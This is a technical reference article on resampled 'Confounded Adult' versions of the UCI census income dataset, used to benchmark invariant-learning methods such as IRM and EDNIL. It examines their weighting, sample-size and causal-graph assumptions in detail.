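# Confounded versions of the UCI Adult income dataset as benchmarks for spurious-correlation methods

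## The Adult income data and the idea of a spurious correlation

Adult-Confounded is a machine-learning benchmark dataset for testing whether a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, relies on a person's sex and race to predict income. Its records come from UCI Adult, a set of US census survey answers that has been a standard test problem since 1996. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*, resampled those records so that sex and race nearly determine the income label in the training data, then reversed the relation in the test data. A classifier that has learned to predict income from sex and race will score well on the training data and very badly on the test data.

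Other researchers have since changed the procedure. "Confounded Adult" here refers to any version of UCI Adult resampled so that group membership predicts income in the training data, but the relation between them is different in the test data. The planted correlation is the link between group membership and income that the resampling creates.

### The records

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) has 48,842 records, one per person, which Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 Census database. Becker kept people over 16 who worked at least some hours and had an adjusted gross income above $100 and a survey weight above 1. Each record has 14 columns: age, type of employer, the survey weight, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and native country. The task is to predict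 whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Later critics have faulted both this threshold and the age of the data.

The "fnlwgt" column contains survey weights, which the Census Bureau uses to match its sample to independent estimates of the population, according to Kohavi and Becker's notes on the data. Rates calculated without these weights describe the people in the file, not the population of the United States. The relationship column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", so a model can still infer sex from it after the sex column is deleted.

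Kohavi and Becker also created the split that most later work uses. They divided the records at random, two thirds to one third, into 32,561 for training and 16,281 for testing. Some records have unknown values for employer, occupation or country, and dropping them leaves 30,162 for training and 15,060 for testing. Papers differ on whether they drop these records, and the quickest way to tell is to check the sizes they report.

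High incomes make up 23.93% of all records, so a classifier that always predicts low income is right about 76% of the time. Trained models improve on this by only about ten percentage points. Kohavi and Becker listed error rates for sixteen 1990s algorithms on the records without unknown values, and the lowest was about 14%. Neural networks have performed similarly. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, reached 85.0% accuracy with ordinary training after removing the sex column.

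### Income by sex and race

Zhao and colleagues give counts by sex for the 45,222 records with no unknown values. Of the 30,527 men, 9,539 (31%) have high incomes, compared with 1,669 (11%) of the 14,695 women.

Confounded Adult divides people more finely, into four subgroups, by crossing recorded sex (male or female) with a binary version of race (Black or non-Black). Creager and colleagues report the share of each subgroup with high income; the subgroup sizes below are approximate.

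| Subgroup | Training records (approx.) | High income, training | High income, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 20,200 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Non-Black women | 9,200 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Black men | 1,570 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Black women | 1,560 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The group sizes and rates imply that 23.6% of the training records have high incomes, which matches the published overall figure to within rounding. For building a variant, it is still better to count from the file, which is easy because race and sex have no missing values. Rounding matters in the smallest cell, where a rate of 0.06 among some 1,560 Black women gives only about 90 people with high incomes.

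Every rate in the table is below one half, so "low income" is the best guess for all four subgroups, just as it is when the subgroup is unknown. Subgroup membership in the original data therefore changes the probability of high income but not the best guess. In the resampled training data, the rates are either 0.94 or 0.06, so the best guess depends on the subgroup.

The training and test columns also nearly match, as they should after a random split, so whatever a model learns about sex, race and income from the original training file will also hold in the original test file. Ordinary test accuracy on UCI Adult cannot show whether a model relies on subgroup membership, because relying on it does not lower that accuracy.

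### What makes a correlation spurious

In this literature, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but that the model should not use, usually because the link will weaken or reverse when the model is deployed. This change is a distribution shift, meaning that the training and test data follow different joint distributions of features and labels. A spuriously correlated feature may still be the most informative one in the training data, which is why models tend to rely on it.

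For Adult, "spurious" also has a moral meaning. The link between subgroup and income in the original file is stable from training to test, so it cannot be called spurious on statistical grounds alone. Creager and colleagues call it spurious because they want to reduce unequal treatment of the groups. They then resample the data to build a test set on which the link fails, which makes it spurious in the statistical sense too.

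### From average loss to invariance

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how wrong a prediction is, and ERM looks for the model $\Phi$ with the lowest average loss over records $x$ and their labels $y$:

$$C^{ERM}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\Phi(x), y)]$$

This objective does not distinguish relations that hold beyond the training data from those that do not. If subgroup predicts the label in the training data, a model that uses subgroup has a lower loss, so ERM will favour it.

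Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, or IRM, in 2019 as a way round this. IRM requires training data that come in several environments, meaning parts that the user treats as separate sources, such as scans from different hospitals. The idea is that a spurious link tends to vary in strength from one environment to the next, while a dependable one stays put. IRM therefore looks for a representation of the data under which the same score implies the same chance of a positive label everywhere. For any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ and any value $h$ of the representation,

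$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_2]$$

A useless model can satisfy this condition. If the environments have equal shares of positive labels, a model that gives every record the same score passes. So the method has to reward accuracy as well, and it has to turn the condition into something that a computer can optimize. The practical version, IRMv1, minimizes

$$C^{IRM}(\Phi) = \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

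The term $R^e(\Phi)$ is the average loss within environment $e$. Minimizing only the sum of these losses over environments is ERM with each environment weighted equally.

The multiplier $w$ scales the model's output. It is a dummy, fixed at 1 and never trained. The gradient with respect to $w$ measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if all the model's scores were scaled up or down. A gradient of zero means that no rescaling would reduce the loss in that environment. A large gradient means that the model's scores are too extreme there, or not extreme enough, and that a classifier fitted to that environment alone would differ from the shared one.

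The number $\lambda$ controls how heavily such disagreement is penalized. Setting it to zero removes the penalty, while setting it very high reduces the disagreement but makes the model less accurate.

For two-class problems with cross-entropy loss, the gradient is the average of $(\hat{y}-y)\,\Phi(x)$ over the environment, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability and $\Phi(x)$ is the raw score used to compute it. This gives one number per environment, which can be zero even when the model is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. A small IRMv1 penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the model meets the condition the penalty stands in for.

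Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) is another method that comes up repeatedly in work on confounded Adult. It also starts from known groups or environments, but it minimizes the loss of the group that is currently doing worst and does not require one classifier to be optimal in all of them.

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) does not use group labels. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) train two models against each other. A learner predicts the label, while an adversary uses the features and the true label to put more weight on regions where the learner makes many errors. The learner then minimizes the reweighted loss. Creager and colleagues point out that, without a term that explicitly enforces invariance, models trained with reweighting methods may still do best on average by using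 the spurious feature.

### Colored MNIST, the template

The design of Adult-Confounded follows Colored MNIST, an image benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues made for IRM. Colored MNIST turns the MNIST set of handwritten digits into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, and adds two complications.

The first is label noise, which flips a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that reads the shape of every digit perfectly is right only 75% of the time. The other is colour, which is either red or green for each image. Colour agrees with the noisy label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. Each training environment has 25,000 images. In the test set, colour agrees with the label in only 10% of cases.

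Pooled over the training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so ERM learns to rely on colour. In the experiments of Creager and colleagues, ERM reached 86.3% accuracy in training but 13.8% at test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. IRM, given the two environments, reached 71.1% in training and 65.5% at test.

A model that uses only colour does best on the pooled data when it is 85% confident in every answer. That confidence is slightly too low for the 90% environment, where the gradient is about −0.087, and too high for the 80% environment, where it is about +0.087. These gradients cancel in the average loss, so ERM leaves the model unchanged. The IRMv1 penalty adds their squares, which do not cancel. A model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has a gradient of zero in both environments, so it incurs no penalty.

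The colour model nonetheless has the lower loss, 0.85 against 1.12 when summed over the two environments. The penalized objective is lower for the shape model only once $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 19. If the gradient's length were not squared, the threshold would be about 1.6. Creager and colleagues print the penalty without the square in their main text and with it in an appendix, and a value of $\lambda$ tuned for one form does not carry over to the other.

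The same authors' dataset appendix mistakenly gives the colour rate as 0.8 for both training environments, while the rest of the text gives 80% and 90%. Using equal rates would ruin the benchmark, because colour would look perfectly invariant and IRM would have no basis for rejecting it.

### How the Adult version came about

Lahoti and colleagues brought the four-way division of Adult by race and sex into this line of work. They wanted to help the worst-served group in a dataset without knowing who belonged to it, so they removed race and sex from the inputs and used them only to evaluate the results. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random high-income person above a random low-income one. Their method, ARL, raised AUC from 0.898 to 0.907 overall and from 0.875 to 0.942 for Black women, the smallest group.

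Their approach depends on the remaining columns containing information about group membership. They tested this with a linear model that predicted race and sex from the other features and the label. The model predicted sex correctly 84% of the time, well above the two thirds that always guessing "male" would achieve. It predicted race correctly 90% of the time, but always guessing "White" would do about as well, since around nine in ten people in a comparison of White and Black records are White.

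Lahoti and colleagues had already resampled Adult, varying the share of women in the training data to see whether their method would still work, but they tested on the original test set. Planting the reversal required altering the test set too.

In an October 2020 preprint, Creager and colleagues set out to connect two fields that used different terms for similar problems. Fairness researchers study how a model treats demographic groups, while domain generalization researchers study how it performs in environments absent from its training data. The preprint treats groups and environments as the same kind of object and introduces environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), a method for inferring a useful set of environments when none is provided. Creager and colleagues called their variant of the Adult dataset "ConfoundedAdult" in the preprint and Adult-Confounded in the 2021 conference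 paper, which was named after the method.

Creager and colleagues say they follow Lahoti and colleagues in defining the subgroups, but they do so only loosely. The supplement to *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* lists the groups as White and Black men and women, in 40,701 records split randomly 70/30. Creager and colleagues divide people into Black and non-Black and keep the original split. The two papers' scores are therefore based on different sets of people, even before any resampling.

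The preprint uses a medical example to justify a reversed test set. A hospital serves two populations during an epidemic. At first, most patients from one population are sick and most from the other are well, so a model can predict illness accurately by identifying which population a patient belongs to. Later the disease moves, the pattern reverses, and the same model does worse than chance.

The reversal on Adult is a way to test classifiers, not a prediction about incomes in the United States. Creager and colleagues describe it as a worst-case "audit" of whether the classifier uses subgroup information in its predictions. An auditor who controls the link between subgroup and label can make a classifier that relies on it less accurate, whereas the original test file never penalizes that reliance.

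## Resampling Adult into confounded training and test sets

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, resample the census records without altering them, drawing some many times and others rarely or never, until each subgroup has the share of high incomes they want. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023, presented at NeurIPS 2022), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, use the same procedure with a slightly weaker planted correlation and three test sets instead of one. Their paper introduces EDNIL, which infers environments with a multi-head neural network while it trains the invariant model.

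### The steps in order

1. Choose the groups. Both papers use the four subgroups of sex and binarized race.
2. Choose the target rates, meaning the share of each subgroup that should have high income in the training set and in each test set.
3. Keep the original training and test files apart, and count the high and low incomes in each subgroup of each file.
4. Compute a weight for each of the eight cells (a cell is one subgroup with one income label) by dividing the cell's target rate by its original rate.
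5. Draw records from each subgroup, with chances proportional to the weights, until the subgroup is back to its original size.

Adult has enough data for only about four subgroups. The race column has five values, but *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that about 86% of records are for White people and 0.7% are in the "Other" category, or about 340 people before splitting by sex or income. Finer subgroups soon have too few high-income records. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an audit on a small Adult variant with 4,522 training records and about 228 subgroups, which leaves fewer than five positive-label records per subgroup.

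Ready-made loaders can change the groups without warning. The Adult loader in AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, has an option that puts all non-white people in one group, which differs from the Black/non-Black division. *FairTest* (2015) reports that 88% of Black people, 75% of white people and 73% of Asian people have low incomes. Grouping Asian people with Black people would therefore raise that group's original high-income rate and change its weights. The loader's documented example also returns the 45,222 complete records from the training and test files in one table. Anyone who starts from it has to recover the original split, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* page keeps as two files, adult.data and adult.test.

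Anyone who drops incomplete records has to do so before counting records to compute the weights. Dropping them raises the share of high incomes by just under one percentage point, to 24.78%, according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, so weights computed from the full file would then miss their targets slightly.

### The target rates

The table gives the share of each subgroup with high income in both versions. The bottom row follows from the target rates and the approximate subgroup sizes.

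| Subgroup | 2021 training | 2021 test (reversed) | 2022 training | 2022 matched test | 2022 balanced test | 2022 reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Non-Black women | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Black men | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Black women | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All records (approx.) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

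The matched test set has the same planted correlation as the training data, the balanced set has none, and the reversed set has the opposite correlation. Huang and colleagues call these sets IID, IND and OOD.

Creager and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.94 and 0.06. In the original training file, 6% of Black women have high incomes, so the targets equal that subgroup's rate and its complement. The 2021 training set therefore keeps the same high-income rate for Black women, and the resampling brings the other three subgroups to the same degree of imbalance.

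The bottom row shows that resampling also changes the overall share of people with a high income. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so giving 94% of men a high income makes high income the majority label, up from 24% of people before resampling. Reversing the rates makes it the minority label again. A classifier that answers "high" for everyone is right about 65% of the time on the 2021 training data and 35% of the time on the 2021 test set.

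### Computing the weights

Write $p(y \mid g)$ for the original rate of label $y$ in subgroup $g$ and $q(y \mid g)$ for the target rate. The weight is

$$w(g,y) = \frac{q(y \mid g)}{p(y \mid g)}$$

Creager and colleagues define the weight more generally, as a record's probability under Adult-Confounded divided by its probability under UCI Adult. The two definitions agree because resampling doesn't change the subgroup sizes or the distribution of the other columns within each cell, where every record has an equal chance of being drawn. These two factors cancel in the ratio, leaving only the label rates.

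For non-Black men in the 2021 training set, the high-income weight is 0.94/0.31 = 3.0 and the low-income weight is 0.06/0.69 = 0.087, so a high-income man is about 35 times as likely as a low-income man to be picked on any one draw. The weights average to 1 over the subgroup (0.31 × 3.03 + 0.69 × 0.087 = 1), as they should if the rates and weights are consistent.

High-income Black women in the 2021 test set have the most extreme weight in either version, 0.94/0.04 = 23.5. The published rate of 0.04 could have been rounded from anything between 0.035 and 0.045, so the true weight could be anywhere from about 21 to 27.

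The test weights also have to be computed from the test file. Reusing the training rate for Black women, 0.06, gives a high-income weight of 15.7 instead of 23.5, and the share of Black women with high incomes in the resulting test set is about 91% instead of 94%. The error is small, but it affects the cell with the fewest people.

The rows can be drawn in two ways. A weighted draw from the whole subgroup meets the target rates only on average. Among some 750 Black women in the test set, for example, the number with high incomes would vary by about 6 or 7 from one draw to the next. Fixing the number of rows per cell in advance and drawing within each cell meets the targets up to rounding, and the result is easier to check. Creager and colleagues write of sampling individual examples according to importance weights, which sounds like the weighted draw.

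### Only sex carries the planted correlation

The target rates of high income depend on sex but not race, although both papers describe the planted correlation as one between income and membership of a subgroup defined by race and sex. Given a person's sex, race does not change the expected chance of a high income.

In the original data, Black men and Black women were less likely to earn over $50,000 than non-Black people of the same sex. The resampling removes both gaps. Creager and colleagues write that their variant exaggerates the original correlations, but this is true only of sex.

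A race gap remains in the totals. In the 2021 training set, about 66% of non-Black people and 50% of Black people have high incomes, but only because women are half of the Black records and less than a third of the others. The gap disappears when the table is also split by sex. Someone who tabulated income by race alone would find a wider gap than in the original file and might conclude that the resampling had deliberately introduced it.

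Matters change again when a model also uses the other columns, as every real model does. Take all the people in one subgroup who share the same age, education, occupation and so on. By Bayes' rule, the resampling multiplies their odds of high income by the ratio of the subgroup's two weights. In the 2021 version the multipliers come to roughly these values:

| Subgroup | Odds multiplier, training | Odds multiplier, test |
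|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 35 | 0.15 |
| Black men | 67 | 0.33 |
| Non-Black women | 0.52 | 115 |
| Black women | 1.0 | 376 |

The multiplier for Black men in training is about 1.9 times that for non-Black men, because resampling raised their high-income rate from a lower start to the same target. The ratio for women is about the same. If education, occupation and the other recorded features fully explained the original race gap, a Black person would be more likely after resampling to have a high income than a non-Black person of the same sex with the same record. If those features explained none of the gap, resampling would cancel it, and the two people would be equally likely to have a high income.

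In the test column, the multipliers change from large to small for men and from small to large for women, as intended, but Black people still get the larger boost within each sex, by a factor of about 2 for men and 3 for women. The target rates for the two races are equal and cancel out of this comparison, so the 2022 version behaves in the same way. Because this effect of race has the same direction in training and test, the reversed test set penalizes a model for relying on sex but has no comparable penalty for relying on race.

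To test for race as well, a benchmark needs target rates that differ by race within each sex, for example 0.95 for non-Black men and 0.75 for Black men in training, with the order reversed at test. The multipliers are still worth computing, because equal or opposite target rates do not guarantee equal or opposite effects once the other columns are included.

### Counting the people behind the rows

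Neither paper says whether it samples with replacement, which allows the same record to be drawn more than once. However, the cells that grow must contain repeated records. For example, the 2021 training set needs about 19,000 rows of high-income non-Black men, but the original training file has only about 6,300 such men, so some of them must appear several times.

The test set has the same problem in a sharper form. These are the approximate numbers for the 2021 version:

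| Cell | Weight, training | Weight, test | People in test file | Rows in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men, high | 3.0 | 0.20 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Non-Black men, low | 0.087 | 1.3 | 7,000 | 9,400 |
| Non-Black women, high | 0.55 | 7.8 | 560 | 4,400 |
| Non-Black women, low | 1.1 | 0.068 | 4,100 | 280 |
| Black men, high | 4.9 | 0.38 | 130 | 50 |
| Black men, low | 0.074 | 1.1 | 680 | 760 |
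| Black women, high | 1.0 | 23.5 | 30 | 700 |
| Black women, low | 1.0 | 0.063 | 720 | 45 |

About 30 high-income Black women supply about 700 rows, so changing a classifier's prediction for one of them moves accuracy on the cell by more than three percentage points. The overall score is affected more by the reliance on about 560 high-income non-Black women, who supply more than a quarter of the test set.

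Cells that shrink or stay about the same size can be sampled with or without replacement. Sampling every cell with replacement leaves around 14,300 different people in the 32,561 training rows, because random draws repeat some records and miss others even in a cell whose size doesn't change. Copying records only in cells that have to grow leaves around 18,200. The choice matters most for high-income Black women, whose cell needs about 94 training rows. The original file has about that many of them, but drawing with replacement would pick only about 60 different women.

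Letting the subgroup sizes change would avoid copies, but it could leave some subgroups very small. With only 30 high-income Black women available, a test subgroup of Black women in which 94% have high incomes could contain just 32 people.

### Effective sample size

Copies of a record do not add information about how a classifier treats new people. If the classifier is right about one copy, it is right about all of them. The effective sample size is the number of independent people, each counted once, that would give an equally precise estimate. For people with weights $w_i$, the usual formula is

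$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When everyone in a cell has the same weight, as here, this is the number of people in the cell. For high-income Black women in the test set, it is 30, regardless of how many rows they occupy.

The standard error of an accuracy $a$ is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 80% accuracy, it is 1.5 percentage points if $n$ is the 700 rows and 7.3 if $n$ is the 30 people, which would give a 95% interval of about 14 points in each direction. An error bar computed from the rows would therefore be nearly five times too narrow for this cell.

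Overall accuracy varies less, since the large cells have thousands of people in them. The full 2021 test set has 16,281 rows but an effective sample size of about 4,100. Random drawing adds more noise and lowers this to roughly 3,300. If accuracy were 80% in every cell, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, rather than the 0.3 calculated from the row count.

The same calculation for the 2022 version gives about 7,200 for the matched test set, 9,000 for the balanced one and 4,400 for the reversed one, before accounting for noise from the random draw. The reversed set, which Huang and colleagues use for worst-case performance, therefore gives the least precise estimates. The errors of the three sets are related because all three are drawn from the same test file. The same 30 or so women account for about 75 rows of the matched set, 375 of the balanced set and 675 of the reversed set.

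Nothing forces a tester to create these rows at all. Scoring the classifier once on each original test record and taking a weighted average,

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

gives the accuracy that repeated resampling would settle on. It removes the noise of the draw, and it keeps the small number of people in plain view. The results are also easier to reproduce, because there is no random seed for the test set.

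### What the plus-or-minus figures cover

Both papers print a plus-or-minus figure next to each accuracy, which could measure variation between training runs, between draws of the test set, or both. Creager and colleagues define theirs as the standard deviation over ten runs for Colored MNIST, but do not define it for Adult-Confounded. Huang and colleagues treat the figure as a standard deviation across random seeds when discussing one of their comparison methods, but do not say whether the test set also changes with the seed.

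One reported score suggests that the test sets stayed fixed while the training seed changed. A variant of EDNIL with part of its training objective switched off scores 91.8 ± 0.0 on the matched test set. If each run had used a fresh draw of 16,281 rows, the draw alone would have moved a score of that size by roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points between runs, so the reported variation would not have rounded to zero.

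Even drawing a new sample for every run would miss most of the uncertainty, because each sample would reuse the same 30 high-income Black women and the same 560 high-income non-Black women. The ± 0.3 in EDNIL's 77.5 ± 0.3 on the reversed test set is therefore best read as variation between training runs, and another seed would probably score close to 77.5. The standard error from the limited number of test people is about 0.7 points, more than double the reported 0.3.

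Comparing two methods is a little easier because both are tested on the same people. An unusually hard group of women lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels. How much cancels depends on how often the two classifiers disagree, which can't be read from a table of averages. The remaining error can be estimated with a bootstrap over people, which draws people from the original test file with replacement, separately in each cell, keeps each person's weight, recomputes the difference between the methods, and repeats this a few thousand times. Bootstrapping the rows of the resampled test set instead would treat the 23 copies of one woman as 23 different women.

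### Duplicates in the validation set

The original split puts different people in the training and test files, so resampling each file separately prevents copies of the same person's record from appearing in both sets. Copies can leak between the sets if the builder pools the files first or uses a loader that has already pooled them.

Validation data have no such protection by default. Researchers hold back part of the training data as a validation set, which they use to choose settings such as the learning rate or the number of training steps. Huang and colleagues hold back 10%. If they do this after resampling, many people in the validation set also appear in the remaining 90%.

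If records were sampled with replacement at the 2022 rates, about three quarters of validation rows would have at least one exact copy in the part used for training. Copying records only where necessary would lower this share to about 60%. Most of the overlap comes from high-income non-Black men, whose records make up more than half of all rows and appear about three times each.

A model that has memorized its training rows will do well on such a validation set, so settings that encourage memorizing, such as longer training or weaker regularization, will look better than they are. Under the 2022 rates, about 93% of the rows for high-income non-Black men would have a copy in the training part, against about 12% for low-income non-Black men. The validation score would therefore be most inflated for people who fit the planted correlation and least inflated for those who break it, which tilts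 the choice of settings towards models that rely on sex.

The released code does not show what either team did. Creager's instructions for the EIIL code cover the synthetic regression data and Colored MNIST, and the repository has no script for building Adult-Confounded. EDNIL's main training program has an option for the share of data to hold back, set to 0.1 in the Colored MNIST example. This is consistent with splitting after resampling, but the program could also split first. Creager and colleagues avoid the validation problem more drastically, by choosing settings on the test set itself.

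A builder can prevent the problem by splitting the people first, then resampling the training and validation parts separately with weights from each part's own counts. Some groups in the validation part will be small. A tenth of the training file has about nine high-income Black women, so weighting the validation records is again better than copying them.

It also helps to give every original record an identifier before sampling and to publish the identifiers with the results. Someone who receives a finished dataset without identifiers can still look for exact copies. YData's *census report* finds only 24 duplicate rows among the 32,561 in the original training file, so thousands of matches between a training set and its validation set can only come from the resampling. The search should include the survey weight column, since different people may look identical without it. The 2022 version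 also allows a check that doesn't require access to the rows. Its validation set and matched test set have the same target rates, so a validation accuracy well above the matched test accuracy suggests that the model was trained on people who are also in the validation set.

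## What the resampling assumes about income, sex and race

Resampling doesn't alter any census record, but it changes how personal characteristics relate to income across the dataset. Among men of the same age, education and job, high incomes are far more common in the 2021 training set than in the original file, and far less common in the 2021 test set. Methods such as IRM look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, so it matters how much of that relation the resampling preserves.

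### How the odds of high income shift

Write $x$ for the columns of a record other than sex and race, $g$ for the subgroup and $y$ for the income label, with 1 for high. Let $p$ stand for probabilities in the original file and $q$ for probabilities after resampling. Sampling by cell keeps the mix of records inside each cell the same, apart from the luck of the draw:

$$q(x \mid y, g) = p(x \mid y, g)$$

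Only the sizes of the cells change. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of high income for a person with columns $x$ in subgroup $g$:

$$\frac{q(y=1 \mid x, g)}{q(y=0 \mid x, g)} = \frac{p(y=1 \mid x, g)}{p(y=0 \mid x, g)} \times k_g, \qquad k_g = \frac{w(g,1)}{w(g,0)}$$

The multiplier $k_g$ is the subgroup's target odds divided by its original odds, which gives the figures of 35 for non-Black men in the 2021 training set and 115 for non-Black women in its test set. It does not depend on $x$, so a surgeon and a farm labourer in the same subgroup have the same multiplier.

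The table shows this as probabilities for non-Black people in the 2021 version. Each row starts from a man and a woman who had the same chance of a high income in the original data, based on their records.

| Original chance | Man, training | Man, test | Woman, training | Woman, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| 30% | 94% | 6% | 18% | 98% |
| 60% | 98% | 18% | 44% | 99% |

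In the resampled test set, a woman whose record originally indicated a 10% chance of a high income is far more likely to have one than a man whose record indicated a 60% chance. No model could predict this from education and occupation alone.

The resampling never changes which of two people in the same subgroup is more likely to have a high income, because $k_g$ cancels from the ratio of their odds. Epidemiologists rely on the same fact in case-control studies, where they recruit people according to whether they are ill. A logistic regression on such data can estimate the effect of each risk factor correctly even though the intercept, the baseline risk, is wrong. In Confounded Adult, the intercept is wrong by a different amount for each subgroup. On the log-odds scale, the 2021 training set raises the intercept for non-Black men by 3.6 and lowers it for non-Black women by 0.7. The test set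 lowers the men's by 1.9 and raises the women's by 4.7.

The derivation also implies that the balanced test set, which Huang and colleagues describe as having no bias on race and sex, may favour women when a model uses the other columns as well as subgroup. Half of every subgroup in the set has a high income, which requires multiplying the original odds of a high income by about 2.3 for non-Black men and 7.3 for non-Black women. If the other columns fully explained the original gap between the sexes, a woman in the balanced set would have about three times the odds of a man with an otherwise identical record.

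### Why no feature is sure to be invariant

Invariant learning assumes that some features, usually written $X_c$, give the same $P(y \mid X_c)$ in every environment. The complete record does not qualify, because its odds move by $k_g$. Leaving out sex and race does not solve the problem either. For any set of other columns $z$, the odds after resampling are

$$\frac{q(y=1 \mid z)}{q(y=0 \mid z)} = \frac{\sum_g q(g, y=1)\, p(z \mid y=1, g)}{\sum_g q(g, y=0)\, p(z \mid y=0, g)}$$

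and the resampling changes the terms $q(g,y)$ on both lines of the fraction.

The most favourable case is a column that has no link to subgroup among people with the same income. The sums then simplify:

$$\frac{q(y=1 \mid z)}{q(y=0 \mid z)} = \frac{p(z \mid y=1)}{p(z \mid y=0)} \times \frac{q(y=1)}{q(y=0)}$$

Even for this ideal column, the last factor, the overall odds of high income, changes from about 1.85 in the 2021 training set to 0.55 in the test set. The same value of the column therefore implies odds of high income about 3.4 times as high in training as at test. Some combination of columns might by coincidence avoid the shift, but nothing in the procedure ensures that one exists.

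A builder can remove this part of the problem by choosing rates that keep the overall share of high incomes constant. For example, suppose two thirds of the people are men, and high incomes go to 70% of men and 10% of women in training, then to 30% of men and 90% of women at test. The overall share is then one half in both sets, but this weakens the planted correlation for men. The data would still need columns with no link to sex among people of equal income, and Adult has few obvious candidates.

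### The assumed causal graph

Huang and colleagues base EDNIL on a specific account of where data come from. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Their graph is

$$X_c \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_v \leftarrow E$$

Invariant features $X_c$ cause the label $Y$, the label causes the variant features $X_v$, and the environment $E$ affects only the variant features. The equations are $Y = g_c(X_c, \epsilon_c)$ and $X_v = g_v(Y, \epsilon_v)$, where the $\epsilon$ terms are independent noise.

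From this graph Huang and colleagues derive two conditions that Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, had proposed for useful environments. Once a model has $X_c$, learning the environment should tell it nothing more about the label. If it has only $X_v$, learning the environment should help. (The appendix prints the second relation with an independence sign, although the sentence after it correctly calls it a dependency.)

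Colored MNIST fits the graph because each image's colour was chosen according to its label. In Adult, the variant features are sex and race, so the graph has income causing both, although they come decades before the income that the census recorded. Education and occupation plausibly do cause income, so the first arrow is reasonable. But sex plausibly affects education and occupation, and the graph has no arrow for that.

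The graph implies patterns of independence that one can check against the data. These patterns matter more than the direction of an arrow, which does not by itself harm a learning method because the method uses only frequencies.

One assumption is that the environment is independent of the label. The 2022 training set and its reversed test set violate this when treated as two environments, since the share of high incomes falls from 64% in the first to 37% in the second. The assumption can still hold within the training data, because Huang and colleagues include a term in their training objective that pushes the environments EDNIL infers towards equal shares of high incomes.

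The graph also implies that invariant and variant features are independent among people with the same income. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives reason to doubt this. It reports a Bayesian network, a diagram of statistical dependencies, fitted to Adult, with direct links between sex and education and between education and income. Weekly hours also depended on sex. About seven times as many men as women worked more than 40 hours a week, and because Adult contains more men, this means the rate among men was more than three times the rate among women. These figures are only suggestive because they do not hold income constant. The network's arrows also do not show causes, since one of them runs from sex to race.

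Redrawing the causal graph would not make the features invariant, because the resampling selects people by the label, income. Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of $Y$ as the invariant features because $P(Y \mid \text{causes})$ stays the same under any intervention except one on $Y$. That guarantee does not cover selecting records by income. Suppose education, occupation and hours were the only causes of income, with no direct effect of sex. A man and a woman with the same values for all three would then have the same chance of a high income in the original file, say 30%. In the 2021 training set, based on the table above, the man's chance would be 94% and the woman's 18%.

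*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) distinguishes this kind of selection from shifts in which the label causes the unwanted attribute and from shifts in which the two share a cause. It proves that no single independence constraint is right for all of these. In one experiment, the researchers made lighting depend on the object's category in images of toy objects. The constraint that matched the true causal graph gave 85.4% accuracy on unseen data, while three mismatched or weaker constraints gave 72.7% to 79.7%.

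For selection, their constraint requires the model's representation to be independent of the attribute among records with the same label. Resampling by cell doesn't change $p(x \mid y, g)$, so a score that satisfies the constraint in the original Adult data also satisfies it in every confounded version. IRM instead enforces equal $P(y \mid \text{score})$ across environments, which the resampling disturbs.

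Even the better-suited constraint has no guarantee here. Kaur and colleagues note that their theory covers selection only if the causal features fully predict the label, or if the noise in the label is unrelated to what determines the selection. Good classifiers still misclassify about one in seven of the original Adult records, so the columns are far from determining income. The noise is also related to the selection, because the income label is one of the two variables the selection depends on.

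### Whether approximate invariance is enough

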